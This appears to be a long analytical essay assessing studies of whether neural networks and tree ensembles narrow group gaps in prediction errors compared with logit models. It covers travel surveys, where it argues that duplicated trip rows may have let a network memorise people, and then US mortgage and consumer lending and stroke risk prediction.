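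But the remaining score depends more heavily on $x$. With four elements of $k$, the true utility has a variance of 4.5, of which the straight-line part of $x$ contributes 1. The logit's score has a variance of 2 before shrinkage, and $x$ still contributes 1. At the default covariance, group membership therefore has a correlation of 0.28 with the logit's score and 0.19 with the true utility. More of the disadvantaged group falls below the cut-off, including more of its actual positives.

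The curve also affects the two groups' decisions differently. Take one person with $x=-2$ and another with $x=2$, and suppose that their other inputs cancel out. Their true utilities are −0.5 and 3.5, but a straight line with the correct weight gives −2 and 2, both 1.5 too low. The second person is still predicted to be a user. The first has a 38 per cent chance of being a user but a predicted chance of only 12 per cent. Among people like the first, the other inputs will often lift the true utility above zero while the logit still predicts "no". At the default covariance, about a quarter of the disadvantaged group has an $x$ below −1, where the line is too low, compared with 6 per cent of the other group.

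The mean errors would show none of this, because the logit includes $z$.

### How far the result reaches

The simulation shows that omitting a curved term from a logit can widen the gap in false negative rates between groups, and that a neural network can reverse at least part of that increase. Zheng and colleagues did not include a logit with squared terms as a control, but it would have done the same with about a dozen weights.

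Equal group sizes are a second restriction. If the disadvantaged group were the fifth of the population with the lowest $a$, the average of $x^2$ would be 1.29 in that group and 0.93 in the rest, and the group variable would begin to act as a proxy for the omitted $x^2$ term. In a straight-line regression on the default design, its weight would favour the disadvantaged group by 0.21, which would offset part of the gap. If $x^2$ had a negative weight in the true utility, the group variable would favour the other group instead. Zheng and colleagues created unequal groups by randomly dropping half of the disadvantaged cases, but they used these data to test a fairness penalty.

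The samples are also very large. By default, each network learns from 800,000 cases, about 400,000 from each group. *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (2018), by a team that included Wang and Zhao, gives an idea of how many cases a network needs. It compares a plain logit with a network of five layers of 100 units, on samples of 100 to a million cases with 20 or 50 inputs and no social groups. When the truth was linear, the network needed about 10,000 cases to come close to the lowest possible loss. When it was quadratic, the logit stopped improving at about 1,000 cases, while the network kept improving up to 100,000 or a million. The network outperformed the logit even in fairly small samples, so it does not have to learn the curve perfectly to be useful. But these figures are for the whole sample. If a group makes up 5 per cent of 10,000 cases, a network has only 500 people from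 whom it could learn anything specific to that group.

The same study also tests a case where the network cannot represent the truth. The researchers added products of inputs to the utility and withheld 5 of the 20 inputs, or 20 of the 50. The network still did better than the logit, but it no longer reached the lowest possible loss. Zheng and colleagues withheld no inputs, so their simulation provides little evidence about omitted variables.

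A U-shaped truth can mask a gap in the logit's results, but it would not do so in this design. If utility depended on $x^2$ and not on $x$, the mirror symmetry would give both groups the same distribution of utility, so the inherent gap would be zero. The plain logit would have no gap either. A simulation would need groups with different spreads of $x$ to reproduce the masked gap, and the network's gap could then be larger than the logit's.

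The simulation may also understate what a network can do, because both groups respond to $x$ in the same way. It leaves out the case in which slopes differ between groups, as they do in the ride-hailing example.

### Other simulations

Researchers have published few simulations that compare a logit and a network by group. The closest recent one, by Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) in *findr*, concerns loan defaults. They generate 10,000 borrowers with six inputs, 30 per cent of them in a protected group. One input has a weight of −1 and is lower by 1 on average in that group, and group membership itself adds 0.2, so the group's log-odds of default are 1.2 higher on average under the linear truth. A second version adds curves and interactions. They fit a logit, a two-layer network and a hybrid of the two, each with ten random seeds.

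The three models predict about equally well under the linear truth, but the network and the hybrid predict better than the logit under the curved one. Medina-Olivares and colleagues measure unfairness by the distance between the two groups' score distributions among people with the same outcome. Unlike the FNR gap, this measure does not depend on a cut-off. They also plot each model against the true risk, a benchmark that the travel simulation lacks. They examine how a fairness penalty changes the models' positions on this plot, but do not say whether the network is fairer than the logit without the penalty. They note that models trained only to predict well can retain the group differences built into the data.

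In *Unfair AI*, Haider, Clifton and Zhou (2022) tested whether models create disparities from data that look fair. They simulated 10,000 college applicants in two equally sized groups, with equal success rates and no label errors. Test scores predicted success only in the privileged group, and school grades predicted it only in the other. The models did not see group membership. When both features were equally informative, selection rates and false positive rates were similar in the two groups. The researchers then made grades noisier. When half of the applicants were successful, the best separate model was right for 99.4 per cent of the privileged group and 84.4 per cent of the other.

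They trained a support vector machine, a decision tree with at most five levels, and a naive Bayes classifier, which draws a straight boundary here. Each gap below is the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's, in percentage points. The FNR gaps follow from the published FPRs and selection rates.

| | FPR gap, 25% successful | FPR gap, 50% | FPR gap, 75% | FNR gap, 25% successful | FNR gap, 50% | FNR gap, 75% |
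|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 7 | 23 | 48 | 44 | 24 | 6 |
| Support vector machine | 6 | 15 | 31 | 26 | 15 | 5 |
| Decision tree | 7 | 22 | 33 | 21 | 11 | 4 |

The tree, which can represent interactions, has the smallest FNR gap in all three cases, but the support vector machine has the smallest FPR gap, so the ranking of the models depends on which error matters. The paper says the tree has the smallest FPR gap, but its own results contradict this.

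Much of the gap is inherent, although Haider and colleagues describe the disparities as induced by the model. When half of the applicants are successful, even the best separate models would have gaps of about 15 points in both FNR and FPR, because grades are noisier than test scores. Naive Bayes widens each gap by another 8 or 9 points. The support vector machine also has gaps of about 15 points, but only because it is about 5 points less accurate than the best separate model in both groups. The study includes neither a logit nor a neural network, so it bears on flexible models in general.

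In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), a numerical outcome depends on five continuous inputs and on indicators for gender and ethnicity. Random forests often have a lower squared error than a linear model on such data, but their average errors within subgroups are not necessarily smaller. This is consistent with the first-order conditions, which constrain the linear model's group errors but not the forest's.

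In all these simulations, a flexible model has a fair chance to learn both groups' patterns. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes how, even with groups of equal size, a network can learn the pattern of the group that is easier for it to predict at the expense of the other's. The difference in performance is then larger than with a separate network for each group. Misleading correlations are another problem. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks made more errors on minorities even when minorities were given extra weight in training. The travel simulation has neither problem, since one rule generates the outcomes of both groups.

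Tests on real tabular data have been more favourable to flexible models. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) reports that, on data about law students, incomes and crime, more complex models generally had smaller differences between groups in at least one measure of performance. The added complexity made no significant difference in a couple of cases, and it did not appear to make any model less fair.

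## Tests on travel surveys

After the simulation, Zheng and colleagues fitted the same two models to data from the US Federal Highway Administration's 2017 National Household Travel Survey. The gaps in prediction error between groups were far smaller for the network than for the logit. However, the data probably contain several identical rows for each person, so the network may have matched people to their rows in the training data instead of predicting their behaviour.

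### Eight outcomes and five group variables

Zheng and colleagues predicted eight yes-or-no outcomes. They compared FNRs for the four that concern the use of a mode of transport: cycling, taking the bus or using a car at least a few times a week, and using a ride-hailing service at least once in the past 30 days. They compared FPRs for the other four: finding travel a financial burden, saying that the price of petrol affects one's travel, usually working from home, and having the option to work from home.

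The five group variables are race (non-white or white), gender, income (below or above a poverty line that depends on household size), region (rural or urban), and whether a person has a medical condition that makes it hard to travel outside the home. Both models received all five and about 50 other inputs, such as age, education, number of vehicles, housing density and the price of petrol. The logit had no squares or products of these inputs. The network again had three layers of 200 units.

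For six of the outcomes, one answer is much more common than the other. Only 11 per cent of people had used ride-hailing, for instance, and 93 per cent used a car often. For these six, the researchers randomly removed cases with the more common answer until it was only twice as frequent as the other. This changes the meaning of the cut-off. A score of 0.5 in the thinned data corresponds to a probability in the population of about 20 per cent for ride-hailing and about 12 per cent for the bus. A planner who added up the scores without correcting for the thinning would also overestimate ride-hailing use about threefold.

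### Results for the national survey

Each cell of the following table gives the logit's figure first and the network's second. Each gap is the disadvantaged group's value minus the other group's, in percentage points, and accuracy is in per cent. All figures are averages over five test folds and use the survey's sampling weights.

| Outcome | Race | Gender | Income | Medical condition | Region | Accuracy |
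|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling (FNR) | 12.1 / −2.7 | 12.7 / 1.7 | −9.0 / −5.1 | −0.6 / −2.0 | 35.6 / 7.6 | 69.7 / 95.5 |
| Bus (FNR) | −22.8 / −2.0 | −1.4 / −0.2 | −21.6 / −1.9 | −14.0 / −1.6 | 69.5 / 11.6 | 77.8 / 97.7 |
| Car (FNR) | 14.0 / 5.8 | −0.4 / −0.1 | 35.3 / 13.3 | 25.3 / 9.1 | −6.8 / −2.6 | 84.0 / 98.0 |
| Ride-hailing (FNR) | 4.7 / 0.2 | 2.2 / 1.0 | 25.0 / 0.3 | 43.3 / 4.3 | 62.4 / 14.6 | 77.7 / 94.6 |
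| Travel a burden (FPR) | 35.7 / 7.1 | 2.0 / 0.8 | 60.5 / 10.1 | 42.5 / 11.7 | 7.3 / 4.1 | 64.5 / 85.4 |
| Petrol price matters (FPR) | 30.3 / 5.6 | 4.7 / 1.5 | 56.4 / 8.4 | 32.1 / 8.3 | 24.4 / 8.2 | 65.2 / 85.6 |
| Works from home (FPR) | −0.4 / −1.1 | 2.9 / −0.1 | 5.3 / −0.6 | 13.7 / 6.5 | 6.8 / 0.9 | 76.3 / 95.2 |
| Can work from home (FPR) | −1.2 / −1.0 | −7.4 / −2.2 | −13.9 / −4.9 | −10.6 / −2.8 | −7.3 / −2.1 | 79.1 / 94.4 |

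The gaps average 19.6 points in absolute value with the logit and 4.4 with the network. The largest gaps are between rural and urban residents in bus use and ride-hailing, and between income groups in the two questions about cost.

In Zheng and colleagues' own figures, the logit's gaps are considerably larger in 38 of the 40 pairs, not in all of them as they write. The exceptions are race in working from home and medical conditions in cycling. Neither exception matters much, because all four gaps are 2 points or less and the models differ by less than the variation between test folds. The two models' gaps also have different signs for gender and for income in working from home, as well as for race in cycling, the only sign difference Zheng and colleagues report. In the two cases they omit, the network's gaps are within 1 point of zero.

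They also report that every disadvantaged group has a higher false negative rate for ride-hailing with both models. The averages support this, but the network's gaps by race and income are only 0.2 and 0.3 points, with standard deviations of about 1 point. Both gaps change sign when the network has four layers.

They warn that planners who rely on such predictions could leave rural areas under-served. This warning applies to planners who count predicted users. A planner who instead adds up the logit's scores and corrects for the thinning would get about the right rural total, because the logit includes the rural indicator.

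### How much of the logit's gap is inherent

A correct model tends to have a higher FNR in groups where "yes" is rarer and a higher FPR in groups where it is more common. The logit's gap has the sign expected from this pattern in 36 of the 40 pairs.

This also explains why some gaps favour the disadvantaged group. In the thinned data, 63 per cent of low-income people and 29 per cent of others are frequent bus users, and the logit misses a smaller share of the low-income users. For frequent car use, the figures are 29 and 74 per cent, and the logit misses a larger share of the low-income users. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that the gaps' having the same sign in both models may reflect existing social inequality.

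The size of the inherent gap depends on how well the inputs predict the outcome. In the thinned ride-hailing data, 11 per cent of rural and 38 per cent of urban cases are users. Suppose a correct model's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and the normal cumulative distribution function converts them into probabilities. The inherent FNR gap is then about 40 percentage points if the inputs allow 78 per cent accuracy, which the logit achieved, but only about 7 points if they allow 95 per cent, which the network achieved.

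These figures are rough, and the gap would be larger if the inputs predicted rural behaviour less well, but they show why the network's accuracy matters. If its 95 per cent accuracy is genuine, most of the logit's 62-point gap comes from the logit model itself, and the network has removed most of it. If no model could do much better than 78 per cent with these inputs, the logit's gap is perhaps 20 points too large, and the network's 15-point gap is too small to come from good prediction alone.

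The same problem affects the questions about cost. About 57 per cent of low-income people in the data find travel a financial burden, compared with 33 per cent of others. The logit's accuracy of 64.5 per cent is low, given that predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 60 per cent of the time. When a model has few other useful predictors, income alone can put most of one group above the cut-off and most of the other below it, which produces a very large FPR gap. In the two-risk population, a missing curve had this effect on the logit with the group variable. In the survey, the cause could equally be that age, income and housing density are weak predictors of how people feel about the cost of travel.

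### What a row in the data represents

Zheng and colleagues list 703,647 cases for each of the two questions about cost, which is more than the number of people surveyed. According to the NHTS codebook, the public data consist of four files, covering 129,696 households, 264,234 people, 256,115 vehicles and 923,572 trips, so only the trip file has enough rows. Each person recorded their trips on one assigned day.

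The numbers of "yes" answers also suggest that each row is a trip:

| Outcome | "Yes" answers in the survey | "Yes" rows in the study | Rows per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually works from home | 16,834 people | 53,400 | 3.2 |
| Can work from home | 18,341 people | 68,296 | 3.7 |
| Takes the bus often | 4,907 households | 24,106 | 4.9 |
| Cycles often | 7,233 households | 43,712 | 6.0 |
| Travel a burden | 47,825 households | 247,300 | 5.2 |
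| Petrol price matters | 59,865 households | 317,432 | 5.3 |

The average person in the survey made 3.5 trips, which fits the first two rows of the table. The average household made 7.1. The study used 703,647 of the 923,572 trips, presumably because some answers were missing. That leaves 5.4 trips per household, which is close to the last four rows. Another clue is that the study uses the price of petrol on the day of travel as an input, and the codebook lists that price only in the trip file.

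Zheng and colleagues do not state what a row represents, so this is an inference, but the numbers are hard to explain any other way.

Repeated rows would do little harm if each described a different trip, but none of the inputs that the study lists is specific to a trip. A person's age, job, home and vehicles don't change between trips on the same day, and neither does the price of petrol. The outcomes don't vary by trip either, because they are answers about general habits and opinions. Someone who made four trips would therefore appear in four identical rows.

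The researchers again used five-fold cross-validation. If they divided the rows at random, a test row from someone who made four trips has a 99 per cent chance of having at least one exact copy in the training data, and a row from someone who made two trips has an 80 per cent chance. Based on the codebook's counts of people by number of trips, about 96 per cent of all trips in the survey would have a copy in the training data. Thinning removes some rows with the more common answer but none with the rarer one. For cycling, buses and ride-hailing, the rarer answer is "yes", so thinning keeps all the rows on which the FNR depends.

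Such copies are a form of leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training. Zheng and colleagues mention no step to keep each person's rows together when dividing the data. Even that step would not be enough for five of the outcomes (cycling, buses, cars and the two questions about cost), because those answers are in the household file. Members of a household share the same answers, income, vehicles and neighbourhood, so a model could learn the answer from one member and apply it to another.

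The logit can gain little from this because it has only one weight for each of its about 50 inputs. The network has about 90,000 weights, while only 4,907 households in the survey take the bus often. The researchers trained it for 5,000 passes through the data, with very light dropout, and kept the best version. In the simulation, "best" meant the lowest training loss. If they used the same criterion here, it would favour versions that had memorised more of the training data.

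### Signs of memorisation

If the network's accuracy came from recognising people, it should be harder to achieve when there are more people to remember. The accuracies follow this pattern closely:

| Outcome | Rows | Logit | Network, 2 layers | Network, 3 layers | Network, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 72,235 | 77.8% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Car | 95,323 | 84.0% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
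| Cycling | 130,939 | 69.7% | 92.8% | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Works from home | 160,110 | 76.3% | 92.8% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| Ride-hailing | 181,132 | 77.7% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 96.6% |
| Can work from home | 204,603 | 79.1% | 91.9% | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| Travel a burden | 703,647 | 64.5% | 79.5% | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| Petrol price matters | 703,647 | 65.2% | 79.6% | 85.6% | 89.3% |

The network's accuracy never rises by more than a fraction of a point as the number of rows grows, except between buses and cars, which are nearly tied. The logit's accuracy doesn't follow this pattern. It is lower for cycling than for any other mode of transport or for working from home, and only slightly above the two thirds it could reach by always predicting "no". The network predicts cycling slightly better than the option to work from home, while the logit predicts cycling much worse. This pattern is only suggestive, because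 the outcomes also differ in other ways and opinions about cost may be harder to predict.

More layers also raise accuracy in every row, by up to 10 points between two layers and four. A deeper network can represent more complicated patterns, but it can also memorize more individual people.

Recognition would reduce group gaps even if the network learned nothing about the functional form. Suppose it recognises a share $m$ of the test rows in each group and gets all of them right, and predicts the rest exactly as the logit does. With $e$ for the logit's overall error and $g$ for its gap,

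$$\text{network's error}=(1-m)\,e,\qquad \text{network's gap}=(1-m)\,g$$

The gap divided by the error should then be the same for every model. For ride-hailing and region, it nearly is:

| Model | Overall error | Rural–urban FNR gap | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 22.3% | 62.4 points | 2.8 |
| Network, 2 layers | 7.7% | 22.2 points | 2.9 |
| Network, 3 layers | 5.4% | 14.6 points | 2.7 |
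| Network, 4 layers | 3.4% | 8.9 points | 2.6 |
| 3 layers, smaller training batches | 13.4% | 39.1 points | 2.9 |
| 3 layers, different starting weights | 4.8% | 13.6 points | 2.8 |

On this interpretation, the three-layer network identifies about three quarters of the cases, and its smaller gap between groups is not evidence about the logit's functional form.

Other outcomes fit the formula less well. For bus use and region, the ratio is about 3 for the logit and between 4.7 and 5.9 for the networks. For income and the burden of travel, the gap shrinks more than the error, and the ratio falls from 1.7 to 0.7 with three layers. For income and car use, the gap stays at about 13 points with two, three or four layers, although the error falls by more than half. This may be because frequent car use is the more common answer, so the thinning removed roughly nine tenths of those rows and left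 few copies for the networks to recognise. More generally, a network may recognise a larger share of one group than another, and it may also learn some real curves and interactions.

Zheng and colleagues show that, in a run with a fairness penalty, the loss on the test data fell much as the loss on the training data did. If most of the test rows are copies of training rows, this is not evidence against overfitting, though it normally would be. The same caveat applies to the small standard deviations in the national survey, such as 1.8 and 2.8 points for the two ride-hailing gaps. They measure variation between folds that share most of their people, and they would be larger if each fold contained different households.

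Zheng and colleagues attribute the network's smaller gaps to its "smaller misspecification error" in the abstract of the version published in *Transportation Research Part C*. A plain logit with about 50 inputs almost certainly misses some curved relationships and interactions. But the survey results do not show how much of the gap this causes, because leakage could produce the same pattern. The researchers also did not fit the survey data with a logit that included squares and products, a model with too few weights to memorise thousands of households.

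Repeating the experiment could settle most of this. Every file contains a household identifier, so one could keep one row per person and put all members of a household in the same fold. If the network's accuracy stayed near 95 per cent, misspecification would be a much stronger explanation. If it fell to a few points above the logit's, most of the reduction in the gaps would probably disappear too.

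### The Chicago survey

Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller survey, conducted in the Chicago region in 2018 and 2019. It gave them 13,730 observations, and they predicted whether people travel to work by car, as 73 per cent do. The 14 inputs include age, income, vehicles and distance to work. The table gives FNR gaps in percentage points, with standard deviations across the five folds in brackets:

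| | Logit | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.3% (1.2) | 91.7% (0.1) |
| FNR gap by race | 2.8 (0.9) | 8.7 (1.5) |
| FNR gap by income | 14.5 (5.0) | 13.5 (11.6) |
| FNR gap by disability | 8.5 (7.9) | 3.8 (3.6) |

Here the network's gap by race is three times the logit's. The two gaps differ by 5.9 points, which is more than three times their combined standard deviation. The comparisons by disability and income are too noisy to interpret because the groups are small. About 2 per cent of the sample have a disability, or some 70 people in each test fold, and even fewer of these drive to work. Low-income people make up about 6 per cent, or around 150 per fold. Ethnic minorities make up 22 per cent, or about 600 per fold, so only the comparison by race has a reasonable number of cases.

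Zheng and colleagues comment only on the signs, which are positive for both models and all three groups, as they were for car use in the national survey. They do not discuss why the gap by race grew. Even if these data also contain repeated rows, the network's ability to recognise people cannot fully explain the growth. If the network had recognised the same share of each group and otherwise predicted like the logit, the gap would have shrunk to about 1 point.

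The logit's gap may have been small because the model predicted "car" for most people. A model that predicts "car" for everyone is right 73 per cent of the time and has an FNR of zero in every group, and a logit that comes close to this misses few drivers of any race. A more accurate model predicts "not by car" more often when the inputs suggest it. If minority workers more often share the characteristics of people who take the train or the bus, the model will miss more of the drivers among them. In that case the larger gap is at least partly inherent. Checking this would require the FNR of each group, but for Chicago the researchers report only the gaps.

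Omitted variables may also contribute. The Chicago inputs include the distance to work but nothing about stations, bus routes or the cost of parking. Two people with the same income and distance to work can have different alternatives to driving, depending on where they live. If the inputs are a poorer guide to those alternatives for minority workers than for white workers, a network will make more mistakes about minority workers, however well it learns the curves.

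## Evidence from lending and medicine

Banks and doctors have used logits and similar regressions for decades, and several research teams have tried more flexible models on the same borrowers and patients. The teams' results vary much more than those from the national travel survey, where the neural network had smaller gaps in prediction error than the logit for almost every group.

Most of the flexible models in these fields are tree ensembles, either random forests or gradient boosting, which adds up small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Both can represent curves and interactions, so they are a fair test of whether a logit's functional form causes a group gap. They are weaker evidence about neural networks, because a tree predicts from the training cases that end up in the same branch, while most of a network's weights affect its predictions for everyone. Their errors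 for a small group may therefore differ even if the two are equally accurate overall.

### One forest and two logits for US mortgages

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2020), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 and predicted default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind on payments within three years. Only about 0.7 per cent of borrowers defaulted.

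Their plain logit has one weight each for income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. A second logit sorts these three inputs into narrow bins with a weight for each bin, so it can follow curves but has no interactions. The flexible model is a random forest, and boosted trees gave similar results. The researchers fitted each model with and without race on 70 per cent of the loans and tested it on the rest:

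| | AUC | AUC with race | Variance explained | Variance explained with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 0.852 | 0.853 | 2.45% | 2.46% |
| Logit with bins | 0.857 | 0.857 | 2.80% | 2.81% |
| Random forest | 0.863 | 0.864 | 3.23% | 3.29% |

AUC is the probability that a random borrower who defaulted has a higher predicted risk than a random borrower who did not, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding only the bins, which let the logit fit curved relationships, closes about two fifths of the gap between the plain logit and the forest. The rest of the gap presumably comes from interactions and from curved effects of the other inputs.

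Fuster and colleagues prove that when a lender moves to a wider class of functions, the best predictions keep the same average but spread out further. For least-squares predictions,

$$\hat p_{\text{new}}=\hat p_{\text{old}}+u,\qquad E[u]=0,\qquad \text{Cov}(u,\hat p_{\text{old}})=0$$

Some borrowers therefore get a higher predicted risk than before, and others a lower one. In the two-risk population, the logit on $x$ gives all 200 people a risk of 0.48, while the correct model gives 90 of them a risk of 0.7 and 110 a risk of 0.3. If the outcome is default, the correct model lowers the predicted risk for 70 per cent of group B but 40 per cent of group A, because more people in A are far from the centre, where the risk is higher.

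The mortgage data show a similar pattern. Compared with the binned logit, the forest lowered predicted risk for a smaller share of Black and white Hispanic borrowers than of Asian and other white borrowers. To see what this would mean for loans, Fuster and colleagues simulated competing lenders who accept an applicant if some interest rate lets them break even. The rates below are in percentage points relative to the market average:

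| | Accepted, logit | Accepted, forest | Average rate, logit | Average rate, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

The forest raises acceptance in every group, most of all among Black applicants, so the difference in acceptance rates between Black and white non-Hispanic applicants shrinks from 12.6 to 11.8 points. But the difference in their average interest rates grows from 0.105 to 0.150 points, partly because the mix of accepted borrowers changes. Among borrowers whom lenders would accept under either model, the average rate rises from −0.04 to −0.03 for Black and Hispanic borrowers and falls from −0.10 to −0.12 for white and Asian borrowers.

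These differences in outcomes do not show which model misjudges a group more. The forest predicts default better, so its wider difference in rates may well be closer to the real difference in risk. If so, the forest would be the more accurate model, but its effects on Black borrowers would still be unwelcome, as with an inherent gap in error rates.

### Better functional form or inferred race

A flexible model can widen differences between racial groups either by learning a real nonlinear relationship between finances and default, or by using the financial inputs to infer a borrower's race. Fuster and colleagues call the second mechanism triangulation, and it can occur even when the true relationship between finances and default is linear.

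Suppose again that groups A and B have 100 people each, and that 60 people in A and 30 in B have an $x$ of −2 or 2. Suppose also that 10 per cent of A and 5 per cent of B default, whatever their $x$. A logit on $x$ gives everyone a risk of 7.5 per cent. A flexible model gives people at −2 and 2 a risk of 8.3 per cent, because most of them are from A, and everyone else 6.8 per cent. The 30 members of B at −2 or 2 get a higher predicted risk than under the logit only because they have the same $x$ as many members of A.

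Fuster and colleagues tested for triangulation in two ways, first by training the models to predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic. The forest explained 8.1 per cent of the variance and the plain logit 6.1 per cent. They call the forest "strikingly better" at this, though its AUC was only 0.753, compared with 0.748 for the logit.

They then split the improvement from the binned logit without race to the forest with race into two steps: adding race and switching to the forest. If triangulation were the forest's main advantage, giving race to the logit should achieve most of the improvement. Adding race first accounted for 6 per cent of the improvement in AUC and 2 per cent of that in explained variance. When they switched to the forest first, adding race accounted for 9 and 12 per cent, respectively. They conclude that the forest's better performance comes mostly from its functional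 form.

This is convincing for accuracy but less so for the differences between groups. Adding race to a logit makes its average prediction for each racial group match that group's default rate in the training data, yet it raises the AUC here by only 0.0004. A correction can therefore matter a great deal to a group while barely changing overall accuracy. Triangulation could explain a larger share of the change in group averages than of the gain in accuracy.

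### Gender in consumer lending

In a study of non-mortgage loans, machine learning models discriminated less against women than statistical models such as logistic regression, and predicted default better. The study, *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022), trained both kinds of model on a large public dataset from a global fintech lender, under rules that imitate different antidiscrimination laws. Prohibiting gender as an input increased discrimination. In a summary for practitioners, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, Ovchinnikov (2022) argues that lenders should collect gender data responsibly, because it may reduce discrimination and even raise profits.

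Fuster and colleagues compare predicted risks and interest rates under an old and a new model, while Kelley and colleagues compare levels of discrimination under several legal regimes. The fintech data also contain many more inputs than the mortgage data, which gives a flexible model more information to use and makes it harder for an analyst to choose the right terms for a logit.

Another possible reason is that triangulation can help a group as well as harm it. It raises the predicted risk of a group that defaults more often than expected from its recorded inputs, and lowers it for a group that defaults less often. If women repay more reliably than men with similar finances, a logit without gender overestimates women's risk, and a flexible model that partly infers gender corrects some of this error. Discrimination increases when the law forbids gender as an input, which fits this explanation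 because it shows that gender carried information the other inputs did not fully replace.

### Thin credit files

No choice of functional form helps if the inputs contain little information about a group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, examined VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, and found that it is a noisier indicator of default for traditionally under-served groups. They traced this mainly to thin credit files, which have too little data to predict default well, and much less to the fit of the model. They conclude that more advanced prediction technology cannot solve the problem. In their simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for all groups cut disparities in approval rates by about half.

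Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute this. They combined a deep neural network with boosted trees and predicted default within two years for a panel of a million US households from 2006 to 2016. They then compared their model's AUC with that of a widely used commercial credit score:

| Group | Credit score | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
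| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Mostly Black or Hispanic postcodes | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Other postcodes | 0.864 | 0.910 |

All groups gained, and the disadvantaged ones gained most. The difference by income fell from 13 to 5 points, and the difference by postcode from 6 to 3. Albanesi and Vamossy also calculated how well each model would predict if young people had credit histories as long and varied as older people's. The credit score's AUC for the young would rise by 0.040 and the new model's by only 0.014, which suggests that the new model is less affected by short or limited credit histories.

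However, the two models were not fitted to the same data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of functional form. The credit score's formula and exact inputs are secret, and its maker may have kept the model simple so that lenders could explain it. Albanesi and Vamossy trained a new model every quarter on 79 inputs, so the improvement could come from fresher training data or more detailed inputs as well as from curves and interactions. Without a logit fitted to the same 79 inputs each quarter to separate these explanations, the study cannot refute Blattner and Nelson's claim about functional form.

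Even a perfect model can have a lower AUC for one group. Groups C and D had equal base rates, but ranking people by their true risk gives an AUC of 0.70 in C and 0.90 in D. So the 3- and 5-point differences that remain with the new model could exist even with a perfect model, or they could come from thin files.

Albanesi and Vamossy also ranked consumers from riskiest to safest with each model. Low-income consumers who went on to repay rose by about 6 percentiles with the new model. (The paper states that low-income consumers who defaulted fell by 7 percentiles, but this omits the gain that its regression assigns to everyone on a low income. With that gain included, they fell by less than 1.)

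People in mostly Black or Hispanic postcodes gained 1 percentile relative to others. In a smaller sample of people with mortgages, where the researchers knew each person's race, Black and Hispanic borrowers lost about 1 percentile relative to others. Albanesi and Vamossy think this is because having a mortgage boosts a conventional credit score but matters less in their model. Fuster and colleagues, who studied only people with mortgages, also found that a flexible model worsened minority borrowers' relative standing while predicting default better overall.

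### Stroke and heart attack

In medicine, *Predictive Accuracy of Stroke Risk Prediction Models Across Black and White Race* (Hong, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) found no benefit from machine learning. The paper combined four US studies that had followed 62,482 adults aged 45 or over, 29 per cent of them Black. It compared two new machine learning algorithms with three established equations for the risk of cardiovascular disease or stroke. These equations compute a weighted sum of risk factors, much as a logit does.

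Their measure is the C index, which is similar to AUC but takes the timing of strokes into account. With the established equations, it was 0.76 for white women, 0.69 for Black women, 0.71 to 0.72 for white men and 0.64 to 0.66 for Black men. The machine learning algorithms did not significantly improve performance, and some of the same researchers state in a later paper that standard machine learning methods do not reduce these disparities. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes Pencina's explanation that "complex math does not help" with data as simple as these.

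If missing nonlinear terms or interactions caused most of the 7-point difference among women, a flexible model should have predicted strokes in Black women noticeably better. It did not, so omitted variables, noisy inputs and an inherent difference are more likely causes. Hong and colleagues therefore call for a larger pool of risk factors as well as better modelling.

The choice between established equations did affect calibration. The equation based on people's own answers about their health came within about 5 per cent of the observed number of strokes, while the one built for cardiovascular disease in general predicted about a third too many. A hospital could therefore improve its estimates more by choosing a suitable regression than by adopting a complicated model.

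Later research has not found the missing inputs. In *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used health records from 554,675 US adults to test a newer set of equations that do not include race. Adding social circumstances to the equations made little difference to accuracy or calibration in any subgroup. This makes social circumstances a less likely remedy, although the study does not rule out other omitted variables and its outcome was broader than stroke.

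In *Exploring trade-offs in equitable stroke risk prediction*, Engelhard, Wojdyla and colleagues (2025) used a neural network on data from the same US studies. They compared versions of the network with and without race or a constraint on group differences, so their results do not show what replacing a regression with a neural network would achieve.

*Stroke risk prediction using machine learning* (2021), the largest comparison that includes a neural network, tested regressions, trees and a network on 503,842 adults in China. Boosted trees ranked people by risk better than the network and the other models did, with an AUC of 0.833 for men and 0.836 for women, so there was practically no difference between the sexes to remove.

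A more recent study shows how unstable group comparisons can be. *A Responsible Framework for Assessing, Selecting, and Explaining Machine Learning Models* (2025) predicted heart attacks and strokes in people with type 2 diabetes. Its regression is GLMnet, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The other two models below are tree ensembles, and the figures are AUCs on test data:

| | Men | Women | Black patients | White patients |
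|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, regression | 0.689 | 0.702 | 0.681 | 0.706 |
| Heart attack, random forest | 0.673 | 0.760 | 0.770 | 0.704 |
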